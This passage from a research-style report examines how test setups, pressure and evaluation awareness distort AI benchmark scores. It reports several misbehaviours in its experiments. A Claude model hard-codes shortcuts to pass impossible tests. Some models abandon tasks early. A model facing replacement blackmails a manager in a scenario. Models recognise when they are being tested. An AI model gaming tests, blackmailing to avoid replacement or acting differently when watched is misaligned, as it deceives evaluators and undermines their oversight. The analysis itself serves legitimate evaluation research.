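They also tried to remove the worry through training. They collected correct solutions from several models, removed any in which a judge found worry, and trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the reasoning in the rest. They report that this cut context anxiety by more than half. On puzzles with 5 disks, which were left out of the training examples, the share of runs with worry fell from 28% to 12%.

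### Whether the worry causes the failures

Part of the 15-point loss follows by definition, because a model that stops writing cannot get the puzzle right. Models that stop also tend to give a reason, so the regression compares a group with many unfinished answers to a group with few. It does not show whether the models that stopped would have solved the puzzle if they had kept going.

Harder puzzles could also cause both the worry and the failure. The regression adjusts for difficulty, but only on average across models, and models reach their limits at different sizes. o4 Mini and DeepSeek R1 both solved nearly every puzzle with 4 disks, but o4 Mini solved about twice as many as DeepSeek R1 with 8 disks. A single constant for DeepSeek R1 cannot be right at both sizes, so the regression may attribute to worry failures that happened because DeepSeek R1 reached its limit sooner.

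The token estimates are weak evidence about whether the models overestimated the length before they gave up. The models made these estimates after finishing, with the answer in front of them, and were asked only about the final list of moves. Giving up could even create the overestimate, because the same error is a larger percentage of a shorter answer. A guess that is 50 tokens too high is a 5% error for an answer of 1,000 tokens but a 50% error for one that stopped after 100.

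The extra length of worried answers could also be a cause of the worry rather than an effect. Longer reasoning has more places for a remark about length, and a model that has already written thousands of words has more reason to make one. In a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid, correct answers with worry were shorter than those without it, the opposite of the result for the Tower of Hanoi.

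Some of the worry was also justified. Igbinedion and colleagues report that the Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk answer needs about 102,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. (One of these figures must be a little off, because they also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles.) About a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures came at this size. A model is right to decline an answer it has no room to finish, so those cases are not context anxiety in the sense of a mistaken expectation.

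It is also hard to say what counts as worry. Three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning using the same instructions as the judges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.48 with each other, and the judges scored 0.42 with them. Random labelling mistakes would usually make the true effect look smaller, so this objection does not favour either side.

The training experiment is the best test of the causal claim because it changes the behaviour and then measures the scores. With 7 disks, the share of runs that showed worry fell from 63% to 34%, a drop of about nine runs in 30. The number of puzzles solved rose only from one in 30 to two, so most of the runs that no longer showed worry still failed. With 5 disks, the number solved rose from 23 to 25, which could easily be chance.

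One comparison suggests that worry is harmful. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a second copy on correct solutions without removing those that expressed worry, it solved only 14 of the 30 puzzles with 5 disks, compared with 25 for the copy trained on the filtered set. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. But the filtering probably also removed many of the longest puzzles and much of the output of the models that express worry most, so the two sets of examples may have differed in other ways.

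Some models seem to abandon puzzles they have room to answer, and a grader who only marks the answers wrong will miss this. It is much less certain how many of those puzzles they would have solved, and the result for 7 disks suggests not many.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, started a public argument about whether AI models can reason. The researchers gave puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, to models that write out their reasoning. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which the researchers took as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

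Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that some of the failures the test recorded were not failures of reasoning. The clearest case was a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The grading software still marked every model wrong for not finding one. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen cited a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The grader could not distinguish a model that had lost track of the solution from one that had decided not to list a thousand moves.

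Lawsen first argued that the answers did not fit within the token limit, but he corrected this after readers objected. His calculation had wrongly assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. If they write the list once, at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and most models' accuracy had collapsed before 9. Lawsen then argued that the models stop early rather than because they run out of room, perhaps because they misjudge their own limits. Igbinedion and colleagues later described something similar, which they called context anxiety.

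He also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he ran only a few trials and the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write it from memory. Knowing the method is also different from carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake, which is what the original test measured. Whether that ability counts as reasoning depends on what the tester wanted to know.

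A small error rate per move is enough to make accuracy collapse on long lists. If a model has a 1 in 400 chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others, its chance of producing a perfect list of *m* moves is (399/400)ᵐ. The table compares this chance with Claude Sonnet 3.7's results in *Lost in Context*.

| Disks | Moves | Solved by Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Predicted from one slip in 400 moves |
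|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 85% |
| 7 | 127 | 74% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 41% | 53% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 0% |

The rough match means that a steep fall in accuracy is not evidence of either worry or a breakdown in reasoning. It does not mean that slips caused these failures, since the judges found worry in most of them. Finding the cause requires reading the answers.

Some failed attempts at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle contain plain errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a 7-disk attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, which made its first illegal move at move 23, continued with more illegal moves and claimed success at move 63. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on up to 8 disks, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, many times what the list of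 moves needs. It concluded that the token limit was not the main obstacle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a model worked on the puzzle in stages. It wrote more text per request as the puzzles got harder, then less once they were too hard for it to solve. The researchers interpret the drop as a mixture of early mistakes and an implicit recognition that the task was hopeless.

Both sides were partly right. The river-crossing scores were invalid, and some models did stop before reaching the token limit, but many of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi were real. Recording the outcomes in more detail would have settled much of the argument. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) proposes treating a correct answer, a wrong answer and an answer cut off by the token limit as three separate outcomes. The Tower of Hanoi needs a fourth, for a model that stopped before finishing even though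 it had tokens left.

### Newer models that summarise too soon

The models in these studies are now old, but *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) reports a related habit in four recent ones. Each model had to answer questions about American government finances by searching a large collection of documents, and could replace parts of its own history with a summary at any time. The models summarised well before the context window was full, which Devoto and colleagues call "context anxiety", a looser use of the term.

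When the instructions said to consider summarising only once the context window was 85% full, most models waited. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% of a 128,000-token window, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 40% of a window twice as large. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never summarised with the instruction but started at 16% without it, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

Summarising early does harm if the summary leaves out something the model needs later. With windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the software did the summarising, a difference of only about seven of the 90 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 summarised earliest and showed no comparable loss, so summarising early is not always a mistake.

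Kimi K3's developers penalised it during training for overly long work, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that this, rather than fear, may have taught it to save tokens even when it has plenty. Training could also explain why some models would not list a thousand moves. People who rate chatbot answers rarely want to read a thousand lines, so a model trained on their ratings might learn to stop early.

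### Emotion vectors and cheating

All of this evidence comes from what models write, but researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions that correspond to emotions.

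They began with 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back in, recorded the activations and averaged them:

emotion vector = average activations for stories about this emotion − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

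Researchers changed only one number in a prompt to check that a vector tracked meaning and not just emotional words. In the prompt, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rose from safe to deadly, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. Hong (2026) repeated this part of the work on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and nine of 11 checks succeeded.

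Activity that accompanies a behaviour need not cause it, so the researchers also used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one, while it writes. They gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task required a function to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model first wrote a correct solution, but it was too slow. The model then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists of that kind. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "desperate" vector's activity rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed.

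Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more often on such tasks, and steering toward "calm" made it cheat less. The effects of steering can be large. In another scenario, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the manager responsible. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. (The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone.)

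This kind of cheating raises a model's score on a benchmark that only checks whether a program passes its tests, even though the program would fail on ordinary lists from users. Pressure can therefore lower a model's score if the model gives up or raise it if the model cheats, and the two effects may cancel out in an average.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the pressure either. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated more often, and its reasoning contained capital letters and exclamations. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes methodical and composed. The judges in *Lost in Context* looked only for worry that a model had put into words, so they could have missed cases like this.

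The two lines of research overlap in one example, a long programming session in which the "desperate" vector also became active when Claude noticed how fast it was using up its tokens. This is only a correlation, and researchers would need a steering experiment on a task like the Tower of Hanoi to show that the vector makes a model stop early. Steering also shows what a vector can do when researchers turn it up, but an ordinary test may never activate it that strongly.

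### Prompts that apply pressure

Most testers have no access to a model's internals, but they can test the effect of pressure by writing stressful prompts. A 2023 paper introduced EmotionPrompt, a technique that adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary prompts, and reported better results. The following year, StressPrompt graded prompts by how stressful they were and reported that models did best at moderate levels. This matched an old idea that people also do best under moderate stress, though the studies of GCSE pupils and university students described earlier found no such peak.

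Any extra text can change a model's score, so a fair experiment would compare an emotional sentence with neutral ones of the same length. The emotional sentence may have little effect on a strong model, just as added context had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*.

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested eight emotional tones on a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The model attempted four impossible programming tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list without looking through it. It then received a follow-up message in one of the eight tones, such as calm, urgent, threatening or shaming, with 20 runs for each. Usman searched the final replies for words that suggest honesty, such as "impossible", or a shortcut, such as "visible tests".

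| Follow-up message | Honest words | Shortcut words | Passed all visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Approval (senior managers are watching) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat (the project may be cut) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency (the system is down) | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure | 0 | 11 | 8 |

The "pressure" message, which looks by far the most harmful, gave the model permission by saying that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so a model that took one was following instructions. The message also contained the phrases "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", both of which counted as shortcut words, so a model that only repeated the message would have been scored as cheating. The calm message was biased the other way, since it said that the constraint could not be satisfied honestly. Usman acknowledges that explicit permission had more effect than stress. Without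 permission, the highest count was three runs in 20, which is not reliably different from zero.

In the last column, only one program passed all the visible tests after the calm message, compared with eight to ten after the messages about urgency, threats and watching managers. Most of these programs also passed the hidden tests, which should be impossible under the rules, so the model had probably ignored the rules and written an ordinary program, which the tests did not check for. Here too, pressure seems to have raised the score by making the model drop part of the task. But the calm message included a request for "the most truthful" answer, which encourages an explanation instead of a program, so some of the difference may come from what the messages requested.

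### How far the comparison with people goes

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the patterns inside Claude work like human emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. A language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, however active its "afraid" vector is. In their view, the vectors influence the output just as any other feature of the text does. They add that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a distinct vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than like fear.

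Sofroniew and colleagues accept part of this. They found no lasting emotional state in Claude's activations, and the vectors mostly track whatever the current passage is about. When the model writes a story, for example, the vectors track the character's emotions. But a model can use everything in its context window, including what it wrote ten pages ago, so pressure early in a task can still influence the end of it.

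The theory that worry uses up working memory predicts that anxiety will do the most harm on demanding problems. The theory has no clear equivalent in these experiments, but models do show a similar pattern for a different reason. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put several problems into one prompt, with no threats and no mention of limits. DeepSeek R1's accuracy stayed at 96.2% on grade-school arithmetic but fell from 82% to 52% on a difficult mathematics competition. Raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made almost no difference, so the models had not simply run out of room.

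Pan and colleagues blame overthinking, which means writing far more reasoning than a problem needs. Two small models each solved 83.4% of another set of problems when given one problem at a time. When given several per prompt, the model trained to reason briefly solved 73% and the other solved 42%. Training for brevity may have made Kimi K3 summarise too soon, but it helped in this test.

Cognition's case most resembles test anxiety. Sonnet 4.5 performed below its ability because it misjudged its situation, and correcting that misjudgment restored its performance. But nothing in the evidence suggests that it feared a bad result, so it is more like a candidate who misreads the clock and rushes the last essay than one who panics.

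Human test anxiety has two rival explanations: nerves hide what people know, or people are nervous because they know less. Both also apply to models, where they are easier to tell apart because a model can repeat a test without remembering earlier attempts, as a student would. A tester can give the same model the same puzzle hundreds of times, change only what the model is told about how much space it has left, and count how many answers change.

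## How effort limits and test setups hide what a model can do

The token limit in those puzzle experiments is one of many settings a tester chooses, and a single bad setting can hide most of what a model can do. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, has an optional "thinking" mode in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that with this mode on, the model scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it hit the 32,768-token cutoff. With the mode off, it scored between 44% and 52%.

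OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, had edited 0.016% of the small model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and raised the first score to 48.1%, an apparent sixfold gain in mathematics. Anyone could have got about the same score by turning on a mode built into the small model. Qwen's developers ship the model with that mode off, so a tester who turned it on would have overestimated what most users get by about 40 points.

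### The parts of a test setup

Each part of a setup can hold a score below the model's capability in its own way.

| Part | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|
| Instructions | They leave out something that a real user would mention, such as the form the answer should take. |
| Worked examples | They mislead the model about what the tester wants, as in the contract clauses that GPT-5.4 misjudged. |
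| Tools | The model has to recall or work out by hand what it would normally look up or compute. |
| Memory | The model loses what it learned earlier in a long task. |
| Reasoning effort | The model gets too little room to think, or, like Qwen, so much that it goes round in circles. |
| Limits on tokens, time or money | The run ends before the model has finished. |
| Number of attempts | One unlucky try counts as inability. |

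A model can also give up early with room to spare, as some did on the Tower of Hanoi.

### Skills that a test demands by accident

Psychologists who study children use the term *task demands* for challenges that a test adds to the ability it is meant to measure. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would make it seem that they did not know it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic question more difficult, but putting the same sum in a story adds a task demand, because the model must also interpret the story.

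Hu and Frank tested the same abilities by more and less demanding methods. One question was how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. The model had to write an answer in the more demanding version, while in the easier one the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to $1.50 and $3. They did something similar with number patterns. For the grammar comparison described earlier and for predicting the last word of a passage, they either asked the model outright or read its probabilities.

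In all four areas, the more demanding method produced lower scores, and the drop was largest for smaller or less trained models. A demanding test therefore exaggerates a large model's lead over a small one, which is another case where the effect of the test conditions depends on the test-taker.

Guessing could produce some of this pattern. A model that guesses at random gets half of the two-option questions right but almost none of the open ones, so its gap is about 50 points. A model that knows every answer has no gap. The grammar comparison is better evidence because both methods make the model choose between the same two sentences.

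Multiple choice is not always the less demanding method. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tricky.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

Test setups can also hide what large models can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, makes one move at a time, and has to work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve every game, but when *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

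The score measures how few moves a player needs. For each completed level it is roughly:

level score = (moves in the human baseline / moves by the model)²

A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, so a very low score may mean that the model is slow rather than unable. To save money, the testers also stop a model that uses five times the typical human number of moves on a level. Because the levels come in order and later ones count for more, a model stopped on an early level can lose most of its possible score. Suppose a model needs six times the human number of moves to work out the controls on the first of five levels and then plays as well as a person. It would score about 94% without the limit and zero with it. The Foundation expects the limit to make little difference because such slow play scores almost nothing, but that is true only of the slow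 level, not the levels after it.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the software around it must send back whatever the model is supposed to remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the standard software lost information. After every move, it discarded the private reasoning in which the model had been working out the rules, and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A model that realised on move 12 that a blue block opens a door would have to discover this again on move 13, unless it had noted it down.

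OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

The Foundation later tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, both ways on games it keeps hidden from developers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

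| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts its thinking into its visible reply, which the standard software keeps, whereas a model with a little private reasoning moves that thinking into the part the software discards. Chance could also play a part, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

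However, lost reasoning probably does not explain the whole difference in scores. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapted setup still raised the score by more than 60 points. Either better handling of long histories accounts for much of that gain, or "none" does not switch off all reasoning. The published scores do not separate the effects of preserving reasoning and handling long histories better, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

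### Hidden ability or borrowed ability

On one reading of these results, the standard setup hid what Astra could do. The people who set the human baseline had no notepad or computer tools, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which the standard setup prevented the model from doing. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its own products.

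The Foundation argues that the standard setup gives a model all the information it needs and lets it decide what to write down. It considers keeping good notes part of the ability being tested, and expects a general intelligence to manage it. The shared setup also lets people compare models from different companies, but an identical setup can favour one company. After OpenAI published its results, The Decoder reported a dispute about whether the Foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

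The adapted setup may instead have supplied part of the ability, as some setups plainly do. The Foundation hired researchers to build software around models using three of the public games, then tested it on others. In a variant of one game, software built at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The builders had in effect written down a strategy that suited some games. By contrast, the changes OpenAI describes contain no strategy for any game, and as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, any developer can use the same features.

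GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, provides a rough test because it played in a similar setup. If memory alone were enough to solve the games, Sol should also have scored near the top, but it reached only 38.3%. Sol played the public games and Astra played the hidden ones, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of 60 points, because Sol's scores in the standard setup were only about 6 points higher on the public games than on the official leaderboard. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between the models themselves. For Astra, the evidence better fits the first reading, that the standard setup hid an ability the model had.

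The standard score is still valid for some purposes. A company whose software discards the model's reasoning after each step will get something closer to the lower figure. But scores from the two setups are not comparable. TNW admits that its coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is between Astra's standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

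The setup also changes the measured gap between competing models. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over it shrinks from about 20 points to 2.5 in the adapted setup, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%.

Tools make it even harder to separate a model's ability from the effects of its test setup. Strands Agents, a maker of software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own setup, compared with about 30% in the standard one. The Foundation warns that anyone who knows the public games can build software that scores 100% on them, so such a score means little unless the games were new to the builders. The Foundation also tested Astra in a setup that let the model write and run programs. Astra built a maze solver for one game and later added a program to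 predict the movements of patrols. The Foundation treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which seems right, although the model wrote the programs itself.

What counts as the model also changes over time, as skills that once depended on the setup become part of the model itself. The Foundation says that researchers first got models to reason step by step by adding instructions from outside, and that OpenAI later built the technique into a model called o1.

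### More tokens

Letting a model think for longer usually raises its score, but each extra token tends to add less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports an early example from the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, an average gain of about 1.6 points each time the computation doubled. A tester held to the $10,000 limit would not have seen the higher score.

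ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. This plateau may reflect the limit of the test setup rather than the limit of the model's ability. Astra's standard scores rose by 16 points from medium to high effort, by 4.5 at the next step and by 3.4 at the last. With better memory, the same model scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, well above the ceiling in the high sixties that someone might have predicted by extending the standard curve.

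More thinking can also cost less. Astra's standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while its run at medium effort cost $48,090, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. Its best score in the adapted setup cost $18,817, which is still about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### More attempts

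A tester can also let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term in brackets is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* tries fail. A model that succeeds on 30% of tries would solve a task at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With ten tries, the probability is 97%.

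The formula applies to a single task with a fixed *p*, not to a benchmark average. A model that scores 30% may have a 30% chance on every task, or it may always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the rest, in which case its score stays at 30% however often it tries. Real models fall in between. In the rewording experiment described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 6% of the difficult maths problems in every one of roughly 20 versions. If every problem had been equally hard for it, that share would have been almost zero, so the model must have failed some problems nearly every time.

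The same arithmetic helps in reading a published score. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If the tries on each task were independent, the average success rate for a single try could have been anywhere from 70% (since 1 − 0.3⁴ is about 0.992) to 99%. That difference matters to someone who needs the model to be right the first time.

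Extra attempts help a user only if they can recognise a good one. A programmer can run each version of a program against a set of tests, and a mathematician can put each proof through a proof checker. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract they have not read has no such check, and picking one of five summaries at random gives them no better chance of a good one than asking for a single summary.

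An imperfect check limits how much more attempts can help. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the user's check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If the user accepts the first answer that passes, that answer has a 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81%, chance of being right, and allowing more attempts won't raise that. On a harder task, where the model is right only 3% of the time, the limit is 24%, because most of the answers that pass are wrong.

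### What a failed test can show

If a model passes a test and did not guess, cheat or know the answers beforehand, it has the ability. A failure has many more possible causes. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has some skill or lacks it, and that a model with the skill would still fail in this setup four times in ten. After a failure, the chance that the model has the skill is:

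(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

Running the test again in the same setup helps less than it seems to. If the software deletes the model's reasoning, it will do so every time, so a hundred failures will have the same cause. A failure in a second setup, with unrelated faults but the same four-in-ten chance of hiding the skill, would lower the probability that the model has the skill to about 14%.

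Reading a model's work can also mislead. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and traced the failures to three systematic errors in reasoning. OpenAI's engineers at first got a similar impression from Sol's attempts, because it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Then they noticed that the software was making it start afresh each time. The errors were real, and Sol still scored well below 100% after the fix, but it can be hard to tell from a model's written work whether it lost its earlier thoughts or never had them.

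### How much elicitation is enough

Testers cannot prove that elicitation is complete, because some untried setup might do better, but they can rule out the common faults. They can start with the settings that the developer uses in its own products, as OpenAI recommends (though OpenAI also gains from higher scores). They can count how many runs ended at a limit, which would have exposed the problem with Qwen at once. Since scores can level off for reasons unrelated to ability, they should also change several parts of the setup before concluding that a model has reached its limit. These checks would not reliably catch a model that was underperforming on purpose.

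Testers also need to adjust the setup on one group of tasks and measure the score on another. The Duke software shows that adjustments that work on familiar games may not help with a new one. If testers use the same tasks for both, the score partly measures how well they know the questions.

One objection to elicitation as a whole is that when a team of experts spends weeks on a setup, the score may reflect their skill as much as the model's. The Foundation gives this as its reason for keeping custom software off its official leaderboard. Most users will never do such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful to people who know how to "extract the intelligence", but reports that most of the feedback on it has been negative. A score from a carefully built setup resembles a person's maximum performance, and an employer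 who expects the same results from ordinary staff using a chat window will be disappointed.

The objection is sound for an employer choosing an assistant but much weaker for someone trying to rule out a danger. A criminal group trying to break into a bank needs only one success in many attempts, can usually tell when an attack has worked, and may be willing to spend $19,000 on it. Its members can also copy a published setup. A tester who gives the model one try, no tools and a small token budget will therefore underestimate the risk. The elicitation should match the skill, money and patience of the people who might misuse the model.

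## What changes when a model recognises a test

The Dutch family doctors did not spot any of the actors who visited their surgeries, so the researchers saw how the doctors worked when they thought nobody was checking. People who test language models cannot count on the test going unnoticed. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long text, wrote that somebody might have planted part of it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

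*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Discussions of it often confuse three questions: whether a model can tell the two apart when asked, whether it thinks about the difference unprompted, and whether its performance then changes. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a chess player can tell a tournament from a friendly game and still play equally well in both.

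### Telling a test from real use

Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure systematically whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models transcripts of both kinds of conversation and asked which was which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models acted as judges, answering up to five yes-or-no questions after each transcript, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation of a language model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

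The researchers summarised each judge's results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

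AUROC has an advantage over counting correct answers because it depends only on the order of a judge's scores. A question that mentions evaluation may raise the judge's scores for every conversation, but if they all rise equally, the AUROC doesn't change. AUROC would still mislead if the question raised scores mainly for ambiguous conversations.

Even with an AUROC of 0.89, most of the conversations a model flags as tests could be real. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the scores follow bell curves. If one conversation in 100 is a test, only about 4% of the conversations it flags will be tests. Some tests are much easier to recognise than average.

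The choice of questions affects the result too. Needham and colleagues picked five that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead searched a list of 20 for the combination that worked best for each judge, which raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. Tailoring questions to each judge is a form of elicitation, as it would be in any other test of ability. The search covered more than 21,000 combinations, so some would have looked good by luck, but the chosen ones did at least as well as the older questions on transcripts the search had not used.

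A judge can also give opposite answers about the same transcripts, depending on the question. On two benchmarks built from programming and office work, GPT-5.4, as the judge, almost never pointed to a test when asked about the motive for the conversation, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where the conversation came from. Both answers make sense for a test that copies real work.

### Clues that have nothing to do with testing

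Transcripts of real use contain replies from whichever model the user chose. To test whether those replies affect how realistic a transcript seems, Li and colleagues collected real conversations with six models and had all six judge them. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, although it should have accounted for none, since all the conversations were real. Differences in writing style explained more of this effect than differences in what users had asked for.

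If most of a researcher's real conversations come from Claude, a judge may look good at spotting tests when it is partly spotting Claude. This is construct-irrelevant variance in a test of evaluation awareness, and it can change which model ranks highest. Having another model rewrite the last few messages did not remove it. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with models from the judge's own family, and offer a statistical correction when there are none. The figures of 0.76 to 0.89 were calculated without this correction.

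A prompt's layout can also mislead models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models could recognise tests among 500 of Needham's transcripts. Twenty-four beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts in which layout and purpose varied separately, so that a real request could look like an exam question and a test could look like a chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Some models had been labelling almost anything laid out like a benchmark as a test.

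EvalDetectBench does not separate layout from purpose in this way. Its tests include many short questions and its real conversations include many coding sessions, so layout may also explain part of the stronger models' scores. Their ability to recognise tests would then be shallower but not harmless, because a model that recognises only the layout of benchmarks will still recognise most benchmarks.

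### Whether the thought comes up unprompted

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and had GPT-5.4 search the responses for signs that the model thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained none. Yet in all six models they found a direction in the activations, similar to the emotion vectors described earlier, that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

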